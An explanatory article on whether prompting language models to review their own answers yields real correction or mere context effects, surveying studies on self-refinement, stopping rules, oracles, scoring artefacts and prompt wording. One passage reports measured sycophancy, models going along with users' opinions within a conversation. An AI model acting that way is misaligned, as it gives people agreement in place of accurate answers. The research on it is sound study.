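# Self-reflection and self-correction by prompting in language models: stable reasoning or effects of context

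## What prompted self-reflection is and what it could show

Prompted self-reflection means asking a language model to re-examine something it has written by checking an answer, criticising it, or reconciling it with another answer that contradicts it. The request, called a reflection prompt, and the model's response are both ordinary text. Models often answer more consistently afterwards, which may reflect a stable tendency of the model or only the effect of the text now in its context.

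Suppose a user asks a model whether 1900 was a leap year, and the model answers yes. The user then asks how many days February had in 1900, and the model answers 28. The user points out the contradiction and asks the model to reconsider. The model writes a paragraph explaining that a century year in the Gregorian calendar is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, withdraws its first answer, and treats 1900 as a 365-day year for the rest of the conversation. The model might now give the same answer regardless of wording or context, or its later answers might depend on the explanation it wrote earlier in the conversation.

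### How a model produces a reply

A language model's reply depends on its weights, its context, and chance. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training has fixed and that govern how the model responds to any input. The context is all the text the model receives as input, including its own earlier replies. The model uses the weights and context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one token, adds it to the context, and runs the model again.

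Sampling means picking a token at random according to these probabilities, and it is the main reason the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are picked. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, but answers still vary in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mostly to server load: a busy server processes requests in larger batches, batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding then makes the sums slightly different.

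How much a model's answers vary between identical runs depends on the task. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models at temperature zero on 6,596 phrasings of school mathematics problems, and between 1.2 and 2.3 per cent of the outcomes changed. Open-ended work is far less steady. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments and the same questions ten times, at the provider's default settings. On average, the themes in any two runs overlapped by only about a quarter. The rate at which answers change or improve when a model simply answers again is called the resampling baseline. A reflection prompt deserves credit only for change or improvement beyond that baseline.

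A language model receives a chat as one long text with labels. In the format OpenAI (2025) documents for its gpt-oss models, special markers open and close each message, and a header gives the message's role: system, developer, user, assistant (the model) or tool. The model's earlier answer is therefore a passage labelled "assistant" in its input, but the model may not have written every passage with that label. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers normally send the whole history with every request, and earlier assistant turns "don't necessarily need to actually originate from Claude". A developer could write the paragraph about century years by hand and label it "assistant", and the model would receive the same input as if it had written the paragraph itself.

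Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI tells developers to drop this reasoning from later turns once the model has given its final answer, except around tool calls. The model then bases its next reply on its earlier conclusion, without access to the reasoning that led to it.

An ordinary conversation does not change the model's weights. If the user deletes the leap-year exchange and opens a new conversation, the model processes the question exactly as it did the first time. The effects of a conversation can last only if someone carries text over, as a saved note or a summary, or if a developer retrains the model. Even Anthropic's option for keeping a conversation on its servers stores text, and deletes it within an hour of the last use.

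### Where the techniques came from

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) was one of two papers from March 2023 that set the pattern. In it, one model wrote a draft, commented on it, and revised it using the comments, for up to four rounds and with no training. Each request for a revision contained all the earlier drafts and comments. The gains were large where quality was a matter of taste. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6 per cent, while the mathematics score rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. Madaan and colleagues attributed the small gain to a failure to notice errors, since ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" on 94 per cent of its own solutions.

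*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to repeated attempts at a task. The model attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the system adds the note to the context of the next attempt. It usually keeps only the last one to three notes. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, the model completed 130 of 134 tasks over a series of trials. A fixed rule triggered reflection there, for instance when the model had repeated the same action with the same result more than three times. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, the model scored 8 percentage points higher with the reflection added than when it saw only its previous attempt, so the written note itself seems to help.

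In the HotpotQA runs, however, the software compared the model's answer with the correct one between attempts and told the model whether it had succeeded. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, objected that much of the improvement comes from this signal, because it stops the model from changing answers that were already right. They call revision by the same model with no new evidence, tool result or outside judgement intrinsic self-correction. Externally informed correction has at least one of these. Intrinsic self-correction often fails, although Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found more reliable gains on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

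By this standard, the leap-year exchange is externally informed, but barely. The user supplied no facts about calendars but noticed the contradiction, and so told the model that at least one of its answers was wrong.

### Three readings of the new consistency

On the continuation reading, having the agreed answer in the context is enough to make the model keep agreeing. Training on human text favours continuations that fit what came before, so a reply of "365 days" is likely after a transcript in which the assistant has just explained why 1900 was a common year.

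Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, showed that a model can give consistent answers without a fixed choice behind them. They told a model to pick one of ten items secretly and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the dialogue into a separate branch and asked there which item the model had picked. When the items were everyday entities, GPT-4o named a different item from one turn to the next about 23 per cent of the time, and did so at least once in every dialogue, while a checking model found no contradictions among its visible answers. The drift disappeared only when the chosen item was in the context. The models are now old, and the branch question produces another answer, not a direct view of the model's internal state. Still, the result fits how the models work, because a choice that isn't written down has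 no obvious place to persist.

The elicitation reading attributes more of the correction to the weights. On this reading, the weights already contained the rule about century years, but the model used it only when asked to reconsider. Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct itself does not give the right answer at once. Part of the reason is that the first answer was sampled from several possible ones. The rest is that a request to reconsider changes the context, and the model may then write out steps that it skipped before. Huang and colleagues treat feedback as an additional prompt, and they warn that it can move a model away from a good answer as easily as towards one.

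Both readings can be true of the same conversation. In the example, the user never stated the calendar rule, so the paragraph containing it must have come from the weights, which is elicitation. The agreement in later turns may only be a continuation of that paragraph. An experiment needs to examine both the paragraph and the later agreement to determine where the paragraph came from and how firmly the answer now holds.

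The remaining possibility is that the conversation changed the model itself. Without retraining, this is false in the plain sense, because the weights after the conversation are the weights from before it. A mathematical result may seem to say otherwise. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the basic unit of these models, a block in which an attention layer gathers information from the context and passes it to a small network. Let A(C, x) be the output of the attention layer for a token x with context C, let A(x) be its output without that context, and let W be the first weight matrix of the network. They looked for a change ΔW that would make up for removing the context, so that

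(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x).

The smallest such change is

ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

Running the block with the context thus gives exactly the same output as running it without the context but with slightly different weights. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the result to every position in the text and to later blocks.

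But the altered weights are only a mathematical description, and the hardware never computes or stores them. ΔW depends on the current token as well as the context. When the context is removed, A(C, x) equals A(x), so ΔW is zero. The result describes how strongly text can affect a model while it is in the context, and gives no reason to expect the effect to last after the text is removed.

Every reply depends on both weights and context, and two models can respond quite differently to the same transcript, so the consistency may not come from context alone. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how this balance varies. They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes, then gave them tasks that tested the matching behaviour, either in the same conversation or in a fresh one. For sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other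 people's opinions, the correlation between stated intention and behaviour was +0.47 in the same conversation and −0.07 in separate ones. For honesty it fell only from +0.67 to +0.53. Behaviour on a test of implicit bias was almost identical across the two settings, with a correlation of +0.98.

Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the sycophancy pattern to context priming, which is close to the continuation reading. They attribute matches that persist across separate conversations to a common cause in the model. They did not use reflection prompts, and only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive match across conversations when the tasks were pooled. Still, given their results, it seems unlikely that one verdict holds for all models and subjects.

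### Context effect and stabilisation

A model gives answer y to question x with probability p(y | x) when there is no history, and with probability p(y | x, c) when a history c comes first. The model's weights are the same in both cases. A context effect is a difference between the two probabilities that c causes, whether or not c is relevant to the question. Both probabilities depend on context, because the wording of x is part of the input.

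Say the model, asked about 1900 in 100 fresh conversations, answers "no" 60 times and "yes" 40 times. Two of its answers, drawn at random, then agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). With the reflective exchange in front of it, the model answers "no" 95 times in 100, and agreement rises to about 90 per cent. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) proposes a measure of the size of such a shift, the persuasion score:

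Σ p(y | x, c) log [ p(y | x, c) / p(y | x) ], summed over all answers y.

The score is zero when the context changes nothing and about 0.33 here, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. If the exchange had pushed the model to "yes" 95 times in 100, agreement would still have risen to 90 per cent, while accuracy would have fallen from 60 per cent to 5. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures movement towards a chosen answer. The simplest form of its score is the change in that answer's probability, which for "no" is +0.35 in the first case and −0.55 in the second.

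Stabilisation is a narrower idea. It means a gain in consistency that survives changes of wording, speaker and surrounding text but still yields to good evidence. The shift towards "no" should remain when the user rephrases the question, when the paragraph on century years is labelled as the user's instead of the assistant's, and when unrelated text surrounds it. If the user then gives good evidence e against the answer, p(y | x, c, e) should differ from p(y | x, c).

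Stabilisation is therefore a kind of context effect. To claim it is to claim something about how the same weights respond across many different histories, which researchers can test by varying the text, deleting it or moving it to other conversations. The claim cannot be that the new answer persists after the conversation, because deleting c restores p(y | x).

### Consistency, accuracy and responsiveness

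A model is consistent if its answers agree with each other, accurate if they agree with the facts, and responsive to evidence if it changes an answer when, and only when, there is good reason to. A model can have any one of these properties without the other two.

If a model answers that 1900 was a leap year in every run and under every wording, even after the user quotes the Gregorian rule, its answers are consistent but wrong. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested several models repeatedly on the same project management exam questions and found that accuracy varied by no more than 1.6 percentage points between runs in any condition. The paper warns that a model this steady can still be systematically wrong, for instance by misreading restrictive wording.

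A model can also answer a question accurately without being consistent across related questions or correcting its errors when shown evidence. For example, it might correctly say that 1900 was not a leap year but also say that the year had 366 days, and repeat that number after being shown a calendar for 1900.

A model can respond to evidence without being correct. Suppose a model is asked whether 1900 was a leap year, and its answer varies between yes and no from run to run. The user then shows it a page from a normally reliable almanac that lists 29 February 1900 because of a misprint, and the model settles on yes. The answer is wrong because 1900 was not a leap year, but the model followed the evidence it had.

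A model can be responsive to evidence without being easily swayed, so whether a change of answer counts for or against it depends on the task and on whether the new text was evidence at all. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a question about Austria's official language that follows a sentence reporting a census in which Tagalog was the country's most common language. A model summarising a news article should keep to what the article says, but a model judging the article's objectivity may need to draw on what it learned in training.

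## Asking a model to review its answer without new information

A model that reviews its own answer without new evidence may correct a mistake or replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and accuracy rises only if it does the first more often than the second. The large gains reported at first mostly had other causes. In better-controlled experiments, review made little difference on many reasoning questions, made answers worse on some matters of judgement, and greatly improved them on puzzles whose answers the model can check against the question.

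### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and then answer again. Earlier papers had reported gains of about 7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and about 15 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Those papers used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing. With that stopping rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent on CommonSenseQA. Without it, GPT-3.5 fell to 38.1 per cent after one round of review and scored 41.8 after two, while GPT-4's GSM8K score fell from 95.5 to 91.5 and then 89.0. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none produced a gain.

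The stopping rule alone accounts for most of the improvement. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. Suppose a program replaces each wrong answer with a random guess among the untried options, and guesses once more if that is also wrong. On average, this would fix half of the wrong answers (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2) and raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to about 88 per cent, only slightly below the actual result of 89.7.

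Repeated sampling can produce similar gains without any review. The model that correctly answers "no" to the leap-year question in 60 of 100 fresh conversations is still right 60 per cent of the time if it answers again, so replacing every answer gains nothing on average. But a majority vote over nine fresh answers is right about 73 per cent of the time, and a procedure that retries only the wrong answers is right 84 per cent of the time. A method that uses several answers per question therefore has to beat a majority vote over the same number of answers. Huang and colleagues made that comparison for multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's work. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0 per cent on GSM8K and voting scored 88.2 per cent.

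Huang and colleagues traced another gain to an incomplete first prompt. One *Self-Refine* test asked for text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly say that all of them had to appear, but the feedback step asked for the missing ones. When they reran the test, review raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0 to 61.1 per cent. When they added the requirement to the first prompt, the model started at 81.8 per cent and review lowered the score to 75.1 per cent.

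In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models could find mistakes and whether they could correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words or tracking swapped objects, and marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tested, located the wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9 per cent of cases. Human annotators without special expertise agreed with each other almost perfectly on the four tasks they marked. When the researchers gave a model the location of the mistake, its results improved on all five tasks. Methods that examined every step separately raised more false alarms on solutions that had no mistake.

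### Human and model revision compared

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) added two controls that earlier work had mostly lacked: each model answered again without seeing its first answer, and people were given the same tasks and prompts. Every annotator, human or model, first answered from the task alone. They then saw the task again with an earlier answer and a short explanation of it, and either kept that answer or changed it.

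The study used three tasks. In the first, annotators read 908 film reviews and guessed the rating, from 1 to 10, that each reviewer had given. The second used MalAlgoQA, a set of 709 mathematics questions. Each question comes with a chosen answer, which may be wrong, and annotators picked which of four lines of reasoning leads to that answer. The third used 250 questions from TISER about the order of events, and another language model judged the free-form answers. The human annotators were crowdworkers in India with at least a secondary education, and on average three to five of them answered each item in the first pass.

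| | Film ratings (mean squared error, lower is better) | MalAlgoQA (per cent correct) | TISER (per cent correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 1.76 → 1.86 (−5.1%) | 75.0 → 74.3 (−1.0%) | 45.6 → 46.4 (+1.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 → 2.24 (−11.5%) | 77.6 → 77.5 (0.0%) | 49.2 → 48.4 (−1.6%) |
| Claude-3.5 | 1.59 → 2.06 (−29.2%) | 82.9 → 81.5 (−1.7%) | 53.6 → 54.8 (+2.2%) |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 (−14.8%) | 80.1 → 78.7 (−1.8%) | 52.8 → 52.8 (0.0%) |
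| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 (−8.4%) | 94.8 → 95.3 (+0.6%) | 53.6 → 52.0 (−3.0%) |
| Average person | 2.43 → 2.00 (+17.8%) | 83.0 → 88.0 (+6.0%) | 38.2 → 40.0 (+4.7%) |

The percentages in brackets are what Tao and colleagues call reflection gain, which is the change from first to second pass divided by the first score. A plus sign means improvement. Only people improved on all three tasks.

To separate the effect of review from chance, Tao and colleagues ran each model ten times with its earlier answer in view and ten times without. On the film ratings, all five models did worse with the earlier answer. Claude-3.5's error was 2.05 with it and 1.59 without. On MalAlgoQA, four models showed no significant difference and Claude-3.5 lost two points. On TISER, Claude-3.5 gained 1.8 points, which is four or five questions out of 250. Tao and colleagues report no significant gain anywhere, but their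 own figures show that this one is significant (p = 0.002), even after correction for their fifteen comparisons.

Two newer models did no better on MalAlgoQA after reviewing their answers. Over five runs, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.8 to 96.4 per cent and GPT-5.2's from 84.2 to 83.1. GPT-5-mini's fall is within the ordinary variation between runs, while GPT-5.2's somewhat exceeds it.

The human gain on film ratings may partly reflect that people had more room to improve. They began with a larger error than any of the models, and even after revising, the average person was less accurate than four of the five models had been at the first attempt. Room to improve does not explain the difference on MalAlgoQA, where the average person and Claude-3.5 both started at 83 per cent, and the person's score rose to 88 while the model's slipped.

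Tao and colleagues think review pulls a model's answer towards what that model would typically say. This would help when the earlier answer is worse than the model's usual standard and hurt when it is better. Models mostly made each other's film ratings worse but mostly improved human ratings, which were initially less accurate. On MalAlgoQA, the researchers also converted the written explanations into vectors to measure how similar they were. Review moved a model's explanation closer to the average of its fresh explanations, while human explanations moved slightly away from the average. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms, such as anchoring on the earlier text, could produce the same pattern.

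The prompt also contributed to the harm. It presented every earlier answer as "another annotator's", even when the model had written it, asked the model to agree or disagree, and added that agreement was not required. When the researchers repeated the film-rating test with a neutral prompt that asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, the models revised far less often, and the harm shrank but did not disappear. Claude-3.5's 29 per cent loss was measured with the original prompt, so it is a poor estimate of what happens when a model rereads its own work.

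### Why noticing errors is not enough

If a model could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it would change both equally often. On MalAlgoQA, the five models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so their revisions do track their errors, but their accuracy did not rise. On the film ratings, the ratio was only about 0.9 to 1.6.

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

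Δ = (1 − A) R − A H,

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and H is the share of right answers that it spoils. When a model is usually right, there are few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil.

For example, a model might get a four-option question right 80 per cent of the time and pick at random among the other options when it changes its answer. Changing a wrong answer then fixes it one time in three, while changing a right answer always spoils it. Accuracy rises only if the model changes wrong answers more than 12 times as often as right ones (0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 1/3) = 12), so a ratio of 3 is far too low. Even a ratio of 21 would be too low for DeepSeek-R1, which was right 95 per cent of the time at first and would need a ratio of about 55.

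Zhang measured the effect of revision on accuracy in 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. It did so for 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. The effect depends heavily on how accurate the first answers are. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0 per cent of its wrong answers and changed 5.4 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because 89 per cent of its first answers were right. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35.0 per cent of its wrong answers but changed 19.1 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because only 17 per cent of its first answers were right. With the same rates and an initial accuracy of 80 per cent, it would have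 lost 8 points. The wording of the request also affected these rates, and more forceful invitations to switch did more damage.

To see what models could do if they knew which answers were wrong, Tao and colleagues added an oracle, an outside signal that is always right. After the first pass on MalAlgoQA, they told the model either that its answer was incorrect and it should reconsider, or that its answer was correct and it should confirm or reconsider. This is one bit of information, and when the answer is wrong, it does not reveal which option is right. Random guessing among the other three options would fix 33.3 per cent of the wrong answers.

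All five models scored higher with the oracle than with ordinary self-review, with gains from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. But they often failed to find the right option. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3 per cent of its wrong answers, Claude-3.5 37.2, GPT-4o 33.4, Mistral-Large 17.1 and Llama-3.1-405B 16.8. Tao and colleagues conclude that the two strongest models can really correct errors once they know about them. The evidence for that is thin, because DeepSeek-R1 got only about 37 questions wrong and Claude-3.5 about 121, so neither model's correction rate is clearly above guessing.

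Llama and Mistral did about half as well as random guessing, which can happen if a model repeats the rejected answer or keeps choosing the same wrong alternative. Much of their benefit from the oracle came from leaving right answers alone. Llama's accuracy was 75.7 per cent after ordinary self-review and 81.6 per cent with the oracle, but about a third of that gain only restored its first-pass score of 77.6 per cent.

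Tyen and colleagues found that correction worked much better, but they told the model where its reasoning went wrong. That is more useful than saying only that the final answer is wrong, because the model can keep the sound steps and redo the rest.

### Does useful review require outside information?

Tao and colleagues offer a general explanation for their results. A model produces its first answer from the question, its weights and chance, so rereading that answer adds no information about the correct one beyond what the question and weights already supplied. They infer that the model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the correct answer by revising on this basis.

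They measure the effect in bits. Let p₁ be the share of ten runs that give the correct answer before review and p₂ the share after it. The information gain is

ΔI = (−log₂ p₁) − (−log₂ p₂) = log₂(p₂ / p₁).

If eight of ten runs are correct before review and seven after, the two terms are 0.32 and 0.51 bits, so the gain is −0.19 bits. For the film ratings, the gain is ½ log₂(MSE₁ / MSE₂), where MSE₁ and MSE₂ are the mean squared errors in the first and second passes. Claude-3.5's error rose from 1.594 to 2.058, a gain of −0.18 bits, and the average person's fell from 2.431 to 1.997, a gain of +0.14 bits.

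As Tao and colleagues say, these numbers are accuracy and error expressed on a common scale, not separate evidence. They also formally define the gain as a conditional mutual information, which can never be negative, but they calculate it with the formula above, which measures a change in log-probability and can be negative.

A model can correct its answer on review even when it receives no new information. Suppose a user asks whether 2,021 is a prime number, and the model immediately says yes. On review, it tries dividing by one prime after another and finds that 2,021 is 43 × 47. The question was enough to determine the answer from the start, but the model had not done the calculation before it first replied.

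The same point can be put in terms of the measure itself. The average of −log₂ p is called cross-entropy, and it has two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy + divergence.

Entropy is the uncertainty an ideal reasoner would still have after unlimited time with the question. Divergence is the gap between that reasoner's probabilities and the model's. Rereading an answer that came from the question cannot lower the entropy, which is already zero for the prime-number question, but further computation can lower the divergence. Tao and colleagues measure the sum of the two, so their argument does not rule out a gain from review.

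People improved in the same experiment, although they worked from the same prompts and had no oracle. If the argument held as stated, it would apply to them too. However, the agreement statistics for the second pass combine people's revisions of their own answers with their revisions of other people's. Another person's answer is new information, so if the main human scores include such revisions, that information may explain part of the gain.

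Some error in predicting a film's rating from a review is unavoidable, because two people could write the same review and give the film a 7 and an 8. But the models' error was above that minimum. Claude-3.5's first ratings had an error of 1.594, while the three best human annotators, using the same reviews, reduced theirs to 1.205 after revising.

The argument still holds in a weaker form. Review without new evidence can help only if the second pass does something useful that the first did not. Tao and colleagues' prompts asked for a comment of one or two sentences in both passes, which left most of the models little room for extra work. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so it had probably done most of the useful checking before it gave its first answer. Researchers have also trained models specifically to revise, but that changes the weights and so differs from prompting.

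### Tasks where review helps

Satisfiability (SAT) puzzles are a good test of this weaker version. Each puzzle is a logical formula made of clauses, and solving it means finding true and false values that satisfy every clause. Checking a solution is mechanical, even though finding one can be hard. Stav and colleagues gave 234 of these formulas to five models and then had each model check and revise its solution. The share solved correctly rose from 34.6 to 65.0 per cent for Mistral Large, from 60.7 to 82.9 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, from 75.6 to 93.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 78.6 to 92.7 for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97 to 100 for Gemini 3 Pro. Review replaced a correct solution with a wrong one on at most 2.1 per cent of the formulas for any model.

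Gains were smaller and less consistent elsewhere. On the open-ended part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they ranged from 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 11.7 for DeepSeek V3.1. On the multiple-choice part, two models scored slightly lower after review. Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, rate how easily someone could verify an answer to each of the 23 BBEH tasks, using only the question. The average gain from review correlated at 0.65 with these ratings and at 0.54 with ratings of how much reasoning each task required. Scores rose by an average of 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and fell by 4.3 on film recommendations.

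Asking models to review their answers had mixed results in Codenames, a word game with no clear test of a good answer. One player gives a clue that should point to three target words and away from three decoys. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7 per cent of reviews, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models changed their clues less often, and their average scores rose.

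These results contradict the claim that review without outside information cannot help, but they do not show that reviewing an earlier answer caused the improvement. In the SAT task, the model was first told to analyse the formula and give a solution, then told during review to check each clause in turn. In BBEH, the model was told it could think step by step only in the revision prompt. Huang and colleagues' standard would require the same instructions for the first attempt. A single long attempt with clause-by-clause checking might have done as well.

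The prompts were more similar on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, where both asked for step-by-step reasoning. All five models improved, but only DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved significantly. DeepSeek rose from 13.5 to 20.0 per cent and Gemini from 16.5 to 23.5, and both had few correct initial answers that a review could make wrong.

Scoring can also create a gain out of nothing. A grading program has to find the final answer in the model's text, and it usually marks an answer wrong if it cannot find one. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, therefore split each change in accuracy into three parts:

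total change = change among answers readable both times + correct answers that became readable − correct answers that became unreadable.

Only the first term reflects changes between two answers that the program could read. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, review seemed to add 14.5 points, of which 0.8 came from that term. Forcing the text the model had already written in each pass to end with an option letter, so that every answer was readable, reduced the gain to 5.3 points. In the eight cases where unreadable first answers were most common, this removed a median of 71 per cent of the gap between the apparent gain and the first term.

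The difference was larger on GSM8K. When a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave an unreadable first answer, continuing its text with "Therefore, my final answer is" produced the right number 63.5 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for two rounds of review.

Under this treatment, review still produced a real improvement of 1 to 5 points for both Qwen models on short trivia questions. In a smaller test of two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, apparent gains reached 27.5 points, but none of that came from answers that were readable both before and after review.

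Results for models from the second half of 2026 look more favourable to review, at least on difficult mathematics. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) compared several review methods on 170 problems with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Four simple forms of self-review raised average accuracy from 42.2 per cent to between 45.9 and 50.3. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy rose from 23.5 per cent to between 30.0 and 32.9, while the change for DeepSeek V4-Pro ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 12.4, depending on the method. *BiVerify* (2026) found smaller gains from the same methods on an older model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, of 0 to 2 points in its ordinary mode and 1 to 4 when it reasoned at length first.

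With 170 problems, each extra solution adds 0.6 points, so the smaller gains could easily be noise. GPT-5.6 Luna's gains are harder to dismiss, because all four methods raised its score and the smallest gain was 11 problems. Zhang's formula shows that low starting scores make it easier for review to produce a gain. Splitting the results as Chen and colleagues did would show how much of the improvement came from answers that had only become readable.

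### Open-ended work

Many real tasks have no single right answer but still have rules. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy the published test. Three language models graded the questions, and a question failed if any of them objected. The graders' verdicts agreed only moderately with human ones.

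Each model wrote four questions per session. The researchers then told it which had failed, had it explain the failures and write advice to itself, and asked it to replace those questions. The average pass rate rose from 23.0 to 44.1 per cent. Unlike a model reviewing its answers without outside information, each model here knew which questions had failed and replaced only those.

Most of the gain can be explained by the models getting a second try. If a replacement is no more likely to pass than a first attempt, retrying the failures would raise the pass rate from 23.0 to about 41 per cent (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23). In the version of the task where models had to invent questions from nothing, the same calculation predicts 31 per cent, and they reached 28. In the version where they could look for existing trick questions outside the test, it predicts 49 per cent and they reached 60, so the retries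 did better than fresh attempts would have.

A plain retry, which asked for replacements without any written advice, did about as well as giving the model keywords or step-by-step instructions it had written for itself. A written explanation of the failure did better overall, by roughly one extra question, but the advantage was not significant within six of the eight models.

When a replacement failed, it broke the same rule as the original 85.4 per cent of the time. Weatherhead and colleagues compared this with 74.7 per cent, the rate they would expect if each kind of failure occurred at random in proportion to how common it was. They took the difference as a sign that reflection does not correct the specific fault. But their comparison pooled all eight models, and a model with a characteristic weakness would repeat the same kind of failure more often than the pooled rate even if reflection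 had no effect.

One of their examples does show a model repeating a specific fault. When asked for trick questions from outside the test, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in number every day. It reasoned that the riddle was not part of the test, but it is one of the test's standard questions. After failing and reflecting on the failure, the model gave the same justification and submitted the same riddle again.

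## How the wording, format and repetition of reflection prompts change the result

The instruction to review an answer is part of the context, so its wording can change the outcome even when the model, the question and the first answer stay the same. Models abandon more correct answers when the wording hints at a mistake, and they correct fewer errors when it favours the first answer. When a user repeats the same request, answers often stop changing after a few rounds, whether or not they are right.

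### The parts of a reflection prompt

A structured reflection prompt usually gives the model a role, a checklist, named fields to fill in, and an order for the steps. For the leap-year question, it might tell the model to act as an examiner who catches mistakes, check the divisibility rules one at a time, fill in fields headed "error" and "corrected answer", and write the criticism before the verdict.

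The role, checklist, output fields and order of steps in a reflection prompt can each push the model towards finding a fault or leaving the answer alone. A model told to act as an examiner who catches mistakes is more likely to report one than a model told to act as an examiner who confirms results. A checklist helps when the model can test each item against the question, as with the clauses of a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) puzzle, but a vague item such as "could this be clearer?" can lead it to object to almost any text. If the output has a field headed "error", the model tends to report an error unless the prompt also allows "none". Order matters because a criticism written before the verdict becomes part of the context for it, while an explanation written afterwards tends to justify it.

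Other prompts favor keeping the first answer. Zhang's arithmetic prompt told the model to treat its previous answer as the default and keep it unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. The model had to answer "keep" or "change", and a program then applied the decision. OLMo-3-7B got 533 of 1,319 GSM8K problems right before this review and the same 533 right after it. The model explicitly chose "keep" 869 times, and the program kept the first answer by default in another 432 cases. About a third of the consistency therefore came from the program's rule, which can't be seen from the final answers alone.

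### Prompts that presuppose a mistake

In *Self-Reflection Outcome is Sensitive to Prompt Construction* (2024), Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues took four review prompts from earlier papers and rewrote each one to remove or reverse the suggestion of a fault. They tested all eight prompts on Llama-3 8B, a small model, with 1,000 MMLU questions. The model's first answers were right 64.4 per cent of the time.

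| Request | Right answers rejected (per cent) | Accuracy after review (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| "What's the problem with the response below?" | 18.9 | 57.8 |
| "Verify that the response below is correct." | 7.6 | 63.5 |
| Say whether the response is wrong and, if so, what is wrong | 40.4 | 47.4 |
| Say whether the response is correct and, if so, what is correct | 29.8 | 53.6 |
| Review and critique the response | 23.4 | 55.6 |
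| Review and appraise the response | 21.3 | 57.5 |
| Examine the response to identify any errors | 32.5 | 53.2 |
| Examine the response | 27.3 | 54.3 |

The fault-finding version lowered accuracy more in every pair, and none of the eight requests brought accuracy back to its starting level. The fault-finding wording also corrected few additional errors. Asking the model what the problem was added about 5.6 points of accuracy by correcting wrong answers but removed 12.2 by spoiling right ones. Asking it to verify the answer added 4.0 points and removed 4.9.

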